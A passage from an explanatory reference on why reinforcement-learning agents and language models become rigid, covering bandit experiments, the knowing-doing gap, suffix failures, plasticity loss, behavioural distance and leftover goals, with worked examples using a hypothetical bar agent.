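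Detecting a gap of eight points takes a few hundred such runs of losses, so a short experiment may still give the wrong answer. The form of C also matters, because if a habit builds up over many choices but the model records only the latest one, the fitted learning rates may reflect the rest of the habit. Researchers can check for this by simulating learners with known settings and seeing whether the fitted model recovers those settings.

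### Frequent and greedy choices in language models

With a language model, experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the history of choices themselves. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026), using Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The task was a *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, in this case ten coloured buttons.

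To create a history, Schmied and colleagues let a random policy press between 2 and 10 buttons and then repeated the last press up to 100 times. This made one button frequent whatever its reward. They then classed the model's next choice as *frequent* if it was the most common button in the history, *greedy* if it had the best reward so far, and *other* if neither. When a button is both frequent and greedy, we can't tell whether the model chose it from habit or for its reward.

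The smallest model chose the frequent button 96 percent of the time and became more certain the more often that button appeared. This *frequency bias* resembles the loops in reasoning models, where repeating a passage also made the next repetition more likely. The largest model chose the frequent button only 14 percent of the time and was mostly greedy. Its entropy rose with the number of repetitions.

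So the smallest model acted as though it had stored past choices, while the largest relied mainly on past rewards. An observer could not have told them apart if each had pressed a button that had been both pressed often and highly rewarded. Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias may come from pre-training on text or from the limited ability of small models.

When the models made all the choices themselves, they explored little. In 50 steps with ten buttons, the smallest model tried 4 buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten steps. With 20 buttons, the larger models tried only 9. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families had similar biases.

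Two details of the experiment affect how these numbers should be interpreted. When Schmied and colleagues replaced the colours with numbers, the largest model tried almost nine of ten options, so its greediness depends partly on wording. They also evaluated at temperature 0 by default, which prevents a model from trying a button by chance.

Greediness isn't always a mistake. With 20 buttons and only 50 steps, the larger models lost less reward than the Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithm, which spends its first 20 steps trying every button. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the short test.

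The rewards in these tasks never changed, so the results don't show whether a model would stop pressing a button that no longer gave rewards. Schmied and colleagues propose changing the rewards at test time in future work.

### Working out the right action and taking another

A model may act greedily only because it has not been told to explore. To test this, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to follow UCB, which gives each option a score equal to its average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. The model had to write out the algorithm, compute every button's score and press the button with the highest. The table shows the results for 64 bandits with 50 steps each, as percentages of all steps.

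| Model's calculation | Pressed the greedy button | Pressed the button UCB would choose | Pressed another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right button | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Identified a wrong button | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The model identified the right button in about nine steps out of ten. When it did, it pressed that button only 24 percent of the time and the greedy one 64 percent. Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

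For this test, the greedy button was the one with the highest UCB score among those the model had already tried. It can differ from the right button only while some buttons remain untried, so the greedy errors were all failures to try something new. In another experiment that supports this interpretation, Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button once at the start. Performance improved greatly, and the largest model came close to UCB, so it could use information well even though it did little to gather it.

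The model failed to act on UCB's scores even though it had computed them correctly. Those scores already include a bonus for exploring, so a short-sighted underestimate of the value of information can't be the only cause. Frequency bias is also unlikely, because the model usually avoided the frequent button. The models did give very high probabilities to buttons that had already produced a reward, which may have outweighed the calculation when the model chose its action.

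Reinforcement learning reduced both greediness and frequency bias. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on the payoffs that followed their own reasoning. With ten buttons, the share of buttons that the smallest model tried fell at first but was 12 percentage points higher after 30,000 updates. When a history contained at most ten repetitions, the model chose the frequent button 35 percent of the time, down from 70 percent. It still often chose that button after many repetitions. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each new button tried increased the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 percent.

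In Cui and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reinforcement learning steadily reduced entropy. One likely reason for the difference is how training assigned credit. In the bandit tasks, Schmied and colleagues credited each press with the rewards from the rest of the 50-step episode, so exploration could earn credit for later rewards, as in LaMer.

### Abandoning the best option for good

A trained agent can earn more on average and still get stuck in a minority of cases. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on bandits with 50 steps and tested them for 300 steps. They measured *regret*, the total expected reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. Some agents learned from the payoffs, some from worked examples of UCB's calculations, and some from a reward of 1 whenever their choice matched UCB's.

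All these training methods reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's regret, and the agents that learned from UCB did as well as UCB or slightly better. Chen and colleagues also counted *suffix failures*, episodes in which an agent never chose the best option again after a certain step. The table gives results for bandits with five options.

| Agent | Average reward | Best option chosen | Episodes without the best option from step 150 on |
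|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
| Trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 of 64 |
| Trained on examples of UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 of 64 |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 of 64 |

The agent rewarded for matching UCB chose the best option most often overall, but it also abandoned that option in more episodes than any other trained agent. Within an episode, trained agents tended to choose the best option either almost always or very rarely, and average regret does not show this split.

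The counts are small. If the agents' true failure rates were equal, a difference as large as six against zero would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, and six against three could easily be chance. Before training, the model never abandoned the best option, partly because it chose haphazardly, taking the best-looking option only 65 percent of the time. An agent that chose entirely at random would almost never have a suffix failure either, so the measure is useful only alongside the reward.

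The agents' written reasoning suggests how the failures happen. UCB's bonus for uncertainty is

C√(ln t / N)

where t is the number of choices so far, N is the number of times the agent has chosen this option, and C is now a constant that sets the strength of exploration. The agent rewarded for matching UCB used a different bonus in 98 percent of its explanations:

C√(ln(N + 1) / N)

UCB returns to neglected options because their bonus grows with t. The agent's version doesn't contain t, so its bonus for a neglected option never changes.

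Suppose the best option's first two rewards happen to average −0.2, and the only other option always gives 0.5. With C = 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used, UCB tries the best option again at around step 150. Under the agent's formula, the best option's score stays at 0.17 and the other's never drops below 0.5, so the agent never tries the best option again.

The real agent followed this formula only roughly. It made arithmetic errors, and when it departed from the formula it took the greedy option more than 86 percent of the time.

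Chen and colleagues attribute this greediness to the training signal, in which exploratory choices are too rare to have much influence. UCB itself chooses the option with the best average 83 percent of the time in the first 50 steps and more often later, so an agent can earn most of the reward for matching UCB without learning when to explore.

These agents mostly compared average payoffs before choosing, so they didn't repeat an option merely because they had chosen it often. Like the bar agent that still refuses its recovered friend, they got stuck because they never gathered the evidence that would have corrected a low estimate.

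## Experiments that tell the three causes apart

Suppose three bar agents have the same policy, which is to refuse one invitation in 1,000, whoever is asking. The *collapsed* agent counts later harm in full and can use context without penalty, but it settled on accepting before the friend started drinking and now almost never tries refusing. The *compressed* agent also counts later harm in full, but its training penalizes using context, with β = 2. The *myopic* agent can use context without penalty, but it discounts later harm, with γ = 0.4.

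An experimenter couldn't tell these agents apart from any record of their answers, however long. The probability of any series of answers depends only on who calls and on π(a|s), and both are the same for all three. The agents differ only in what further training would do to them, so the experimenter has to change something and then keep training. Similarly, psychologists devalue a rat's food because they can't tell from its lever presses alone why it is pressing.

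Raising the temperature doesn't help either, because it only rescales scores that the three agents share.

### What each change should do

An experimenter can test for myopia by making the harm immediate, so that accepting the friend's invitation brings −1 at once. This removes the myopic agent's only reason to accept. Because its refusals are still very rare, it's better to make yes and no equally likely for every caller before continuing training. Without this reset, and with a learning rate of 0.1, the agent would refuse only about one in 900 of the friend's invitations after receiving another 1,000 of them, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly rule out myopia.

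The predictions below are this reference's own derivation from the formulas for relearning, compression and discounting. They are not experimental results.

| Change | Collapsed agent | Compressed agent | Myopic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature to 3, without training | Refuses 9% of all invitations | Refuses 9% of all invitations | Refuses 9% of all invitations |
| Restore refusals, then train | Learns to refuse the friend | Refuses the friend at first, then returns to yes | Returns to yes |
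| Restore refusals, make the harm immediate, then train | Learns to refuse the friend | Refuses the friend at first, then returns to yes | Learns to refuse the friend |
| Restore refusals, let the friend send 30% of invitations, then train | Learns to refuse the friend | Ends up refusing the friend 70% of the time | Returns to yes |

With refusals restored, the collapsed agent reaches a refusal rate of 90 percent after only about 130 of the friend's invitations. The myopic agent's refusal rate falls instead, but it takes about 660 of the friend's invitations to drop to 10 percent, because accepting the friend is better by only 0.2 at this agent's discount factor.

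The compressed agent refuses the friend 88 percent of the time at first. It goes back to saying yes only gradually, as refusals become rarer overall, so someone who stopped the experiment early would wrongly conclude that low entropy was the cause.

Letting the friend send 30 percent of invitations lowers the compression threshold from 2.20 to 0.85, below this agent's β of 2. The agent then refuses the friend about 70 percent of the time and everyone else about 4 percent. Collapsed agents whose refusals nobody has restored also meet the friend three times as often, so they relearn three times as fast per evening. To avoid mistaking this speedup for a cure, the experimenter should measure progress per invitation from the friend.

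Sharing parameters across callers can also make an agent neglect the friend, even without a penalty for using context. If training restarts from an even split, such an agent repeats its original training, and its acceptance of the friend climbs to nearly 99 percent before it falls. When the friend sends 30 percent of invitations, acceptance peaks at only about 53 percent. More frequent invitations from the friend therefore reveal both forms of simplicity.

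### Why raising the discount factor is a poor test

An experimenter could also test for myopia by raising γ instead of moving the harm, but raising γ changes more than the weight of one consequence. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They fix the states, the actions and the immediate reward for each action, let the actions lead to any states, and count the policies that are optimal in at least one of the resulting worlds.

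At γ = 0 there is only one such policy, apart from ties, because only immediate rewards matter. The count never falls as γ rises. When γ is close enough to 1, the count is at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, as long as the best immediate reward isn't the same in every state. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

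The count can't fall, because a longer horizon in a slower world has the same effect as a shorter horizon in the original. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5, and the world is then slowed so that at each step it has an 89 percent chance of staying in its current state and otherwise moves on as before. At γ = 0.9, every policy's return in the slower world is a fixed multiple of its return in the original at γ = 0.5, so the same policy is still optimal.

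Jiang and his co-authors explain why planning with a short horizon sometimes works better. A planner that has estimated its world from little data can overfit, and a shorter horizon limits the damage by reducing the number of candidate policies. In 1,000 small random worlds, with performance judged at γ = 0.99, the best γ for planning was on average well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, Hsu and co-authors also attribute the success of short horizons to a simpler class of policies.

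The 2015 paper also gives an upper limit on the reward lost through a short horizon and limited data. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) criticizes such limits as loose because they don't account for the decision problem's structure. A calculation supports this criticism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy is planned at γ = 0.5 but evaluated at γ = 0.99, the short horizon alone contributes 98 to the limit, while the most any policy can earn is 100. The theorem about the number of policies doesn't depend on this limit.

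The number of possible policies differs from policy complexity, I(S;A). The one policy left at γ = 0 takes the action with the best immediate reward in each state, which may vary between states. In the bar, this policy accepts everyone. If the harm is immediate, the policy refuses the friend instead, and its complexity is 0.469 bits.

Horizon and complexity still interact in the bar example, because a lower γ shrinks the benefit of refusing the friend, which may then not outweigh the penalty for using context. Refusing is better than accepting by 1 at γ = 1, but only by 0.6 at γ = 0.8. An agent with β = 3 refuses the friend 55 percent of the time at γ = 1, but accepts every invitation when γ is below about 0.88.

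This makes single experiments misleading. If the agent has γ = 0.8 and β = 3, making the harm immediate restores some refusals and removing the penalty on context restores all of them, so either experiment alone would seem to identify the cause. If it has γ = 0.4 and β = 2, neither change alone has a lasting effect, so each experiment would seem to rule out the cause it tests. An experimenter therefore needs to test the changes both separately and together.

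### Why an entropy bonus is a poor test

Adding an entropy bonus to test for low entropy can mislead, because the bonus changes what the agent is optimizing. With a bonus weight of 0.2, the myopic agent's best policy refuses the friend 27 percent of the time and everyone else 0.7 percent. This difference could be mistaken for recovered sensitivity to context, but the agent still undervalues the harm. It refuses the friend more often only because refusing lowers its return by 0.2 there and by 1 elsewhere. Restoring refusals once, with no lasting bonus, avoids this problem because it leaves the rewards unchanged.

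The same difficulty arises with the methods that developers use on language models. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that several of these methods work by strengthening updates from tokens that raise entropy or weakening updates from tokens that lower it. Jin and colleagues propose a method that does this explicitly, by adjusting how much tokens with positive advantages count in training. Such methods also change how strongly the model learns from its successes, so if a model became less rigid under one of them, the cause could be either the extra randomness or the change in what the model learned.

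If an agent stays rigid under an entropy bonus, the result is also hard to interpret. The rigidity may have another cause, or the bonus may have disrupted the agent's learning. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that entropy regularization can make training unstable and that KL constraints can restrict gains in reward.

### Networks that can no longer learn

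Restoring refusals assumes that the agent can still learn from them. Some networks can't, for reasons unrelated to which actions they try. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks didn't get harder, but networks that reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early ones did about as badly as a linear model, or worse, by the 2,000th. A classifier's answers don't affect which examples it receives, so a lack of exploration can't explain this decline.

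Dohare and colleagues found a similar decline in reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and its weights had kept growing.

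These results complicate the low-entropy explanation, because a collapsed policy and a network without plasticity both fail to relearn. Dohare and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, the ability to learn is confounded with the ability to generate informative data. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, also adds randomness, but to the network's units rather than to the choice of actions, by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. A penalty on large weights helped too, but on its own it made the network's weights so small that the robot couldn't commit to a good way of walking.

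An experimenter could separate the two problems in the bar agent by training a copy of its network and a new network directly on the same labelled examples, such as "friend: no". If the copy learns much more slowly, it has lost plasticity. If both learn equally fast, the agent's difficulty was probably that it never tried refusing. The same test would help explain Petrenko and colleagues' finding that collapsed language models were slower to learn a second task.

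In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) used a test of this kind on language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They repeatedly trained each model on eight languages in turn. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it improved, and discarded the copy.

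The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle. An 83-million-parameter model started to slow down only after the seventh, and the largest model later still. At first, learning other languages helped the larger models with Vietnamese, though the gain for the largest was only a little over 1.5 percent. Larger models slowed down later, but the delay grew less than proportionally with model size, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect that scale alone won't prevent the problem. They also found the slowdown when the mixture of languages stayed constant.

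These models only predicted text and took no actions that affected their data, so this is good evidence that plasticity loss can occur without entropy collapse from reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about deployed language models that behave rigidly, because those are far larger. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found inactive units and growing weights in these models too, but they did not find a single cause.

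### Holding the observation fixed

Before asking why an agent ignores context, an experimenter has to establish that it does. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, tests this by giving an agent two different histories that end in the same observation o*. If the histories leave it with memories h₀ and h₁, the *behavioural distance* is

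d = Σₐ |π(a|o*, h₀) − π(a|o*, h₁)|

This distance is 0 if the agent acts the same after both histories and 2 if it never takes the same action after both. When a history can leave the agent with any of several memories, Galozy first averages the probabilities over them. For the bar agent, the histories could be a call from the friend and a call from someone else, and the observation could be the door of the bar, which looks the same every evening. The always-yes agent then has a distance of 0, while an agent that goes in unless the friend called has a distance of 2.

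Unlike mutual information, this distance doesn't fall to zero if the friend stops calling, because the experimenter chooses which histories to compare. It also reveals the shortcut that Suau and colleagues found in their maze agents, which used their location in place of a signal they had seen earlier. Such an agent takes the same action in the same place, whichever signal it saw.

Galozy proves that a small distance d limits how well an agent can do when circumstances change. If the two histories call for different actions and a wrong action loses at least Δ, the agent loses at least (Δ/2)(1 − d) for the worst mixture of histories. This bound can be tightened to (Δ/2)(1 − d/2), because probabilities sum to 1 and so no single action's probability can differ by more than d/2 between the two histories.

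A good average return can hide this weakness. In a small grid world, Galozy compared an agent that looked for a clue about the goal's location with one that ignored the clue and always went to the usual place. The goal was there 90 percent of the time, so the second agent did well. When Galozy reversed the odds, the second agent's return fell sharply, while the first agent's stayed stable. Similarly, if the friend in the bar example sent nine invitations in ten, the always-yes agent's average would fall from 0.80 to −0.80 per invitation, while an agent that refuses only the friend would still earn 0.10.

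Galozy also studied how training can destroy sensitivity that an agent already has. In another task, the agent saw one of two signals, went through several distracting steps, and then had to give the answer that matched the signal. Galozy trained agents with both signals equally common until their distance was above 1.9, then continued training with one signal more common. When that signal appeared 60 percent of the time, the final distance was 1.94. At 90 percent it was 1.85, and at 98 percent it was 1.37, although the return under the usual mixture stayed close to its best.

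The paper explains this as a contest between two gradients. Let δ be the share of episodes with the rarer signal. If training on the common signal reduces the distance with a strength of at least k, and training on the rare one can oppose this with a strength of at most L, the distance shrinks whenever

δ < k/(k + L)

If k is a ninth of L, this happens when the rare signal appears in fewer than one episode in ten. The theorem doesn't give the sizes of k and L or prove that common training always reduces the distance. Galozy measured the combined force in the 98 percent condition and found that it pushed towards a smaller distance.

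Galozy kept γ (0.99) and the entropy bonus (0.02) fixed while varying the mixture, so neither setting explains why agents lost more sensitivity at 98 percent than at 60. The pattern seems to fit the simplicity explanation better, in which agents stop responding to rare contexts first. Limited capacity is an unlikely reason, because networks with four times as many units lost about as much sensitivity. But training also included weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero and might erase a distinction that rewards rarely reinforce. Running the 98 percent condition without weight decay would test that.

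The distance is 0 for the collapsed, compressed and myopic agents alike, so it shows that they ignore the caller but not why. Measuring it repeatedly after one of the changes in the intervention table is more useful, because this shows whether new refusals are specific to the friend.

### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's training history can also give it preferences that none of the current settings explain. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

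The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the preferred object in about 90 percent of the comparisons that Brown and Young had held back. The choices also reflected earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds.

The agents could relearn. When the goal changed, they often did worse for a while and then quickly recovered. But the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so nothing in it taught the agents to stop wanting them. An agent can therefore master a new task and still keep an old preference that the task never tests.

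When the two goals shared a feature, the old goal also interfered with learning the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a model that gives every colour and shape a value and adds the values of each object's colour and shape. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until they sum to a fixed level, 1/τ. The fitted τ is about 0.70, so this level is about 1.43.

Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 0.72. A red cross therefore already has a value of 0.72, so training adds only another 0.72, split equally between red and cross. Red rises to 1.07, diamond stays at 0.72, and cross reaches only 0.36, half of what it would have reached if the agent had trained on the red cross from the beginning.

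The actual agents learned some features more easily than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. The full model allows for this and predicts the agents' choices with an average error of 0.151, much better than the 0.204 of a version that considers only the last goal. Guessing gives 0.368. A version that ignores the order of the goals does almost as well as the full model, at 0.153, so the agents' choices depended heavily on what they had trained on but much less on the order.

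The importance of easily learned features supports a version of the simplicity explanation. The study can't compare it with the other two, because all agents had the same γ (0.95) and entropy bonus (0.01). A longer horizon or more randomness might have made the old preferences fade. Repeating some of the pairs with different values of γ and the bonus would test this with fairly little compute. Each agent also had only one random starting point, although patterns that recur across many combinations of goals are unlikely to be accidents.

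### Testing a model without retraining it

Most people who test commercial language models can't change how the models were trained, but they can change the environment, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) did in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*. Five models played a grid game in which they had to collect keys and leave through a door. During play, the rules for movement could change, hazards could spread and sensors could give false readings. With all disturbances active, no model won more than half of its games at any grid size. Some held on to early guesses about the hidden rules or failed to adjust after a change.

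Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then switched off all the disturbances and varied one at a time. This can show which conditions a model handles badly, but not whether the cause was low entropy, simplicity or a short horizon in training. The comparisons are also rough. Each condition had only five games, so one extra win raises the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Galozy's method would give a more direct test. The models received a log of recent events along with their current view, so a tester could keep the view the same and change only the lines about failed moves. If a model's next action never depended on those lines, it would not be using the evidence that its moves had become unreliable. A model that did respond to them could still act poorly, for example by using too much energy to check its surroundings.
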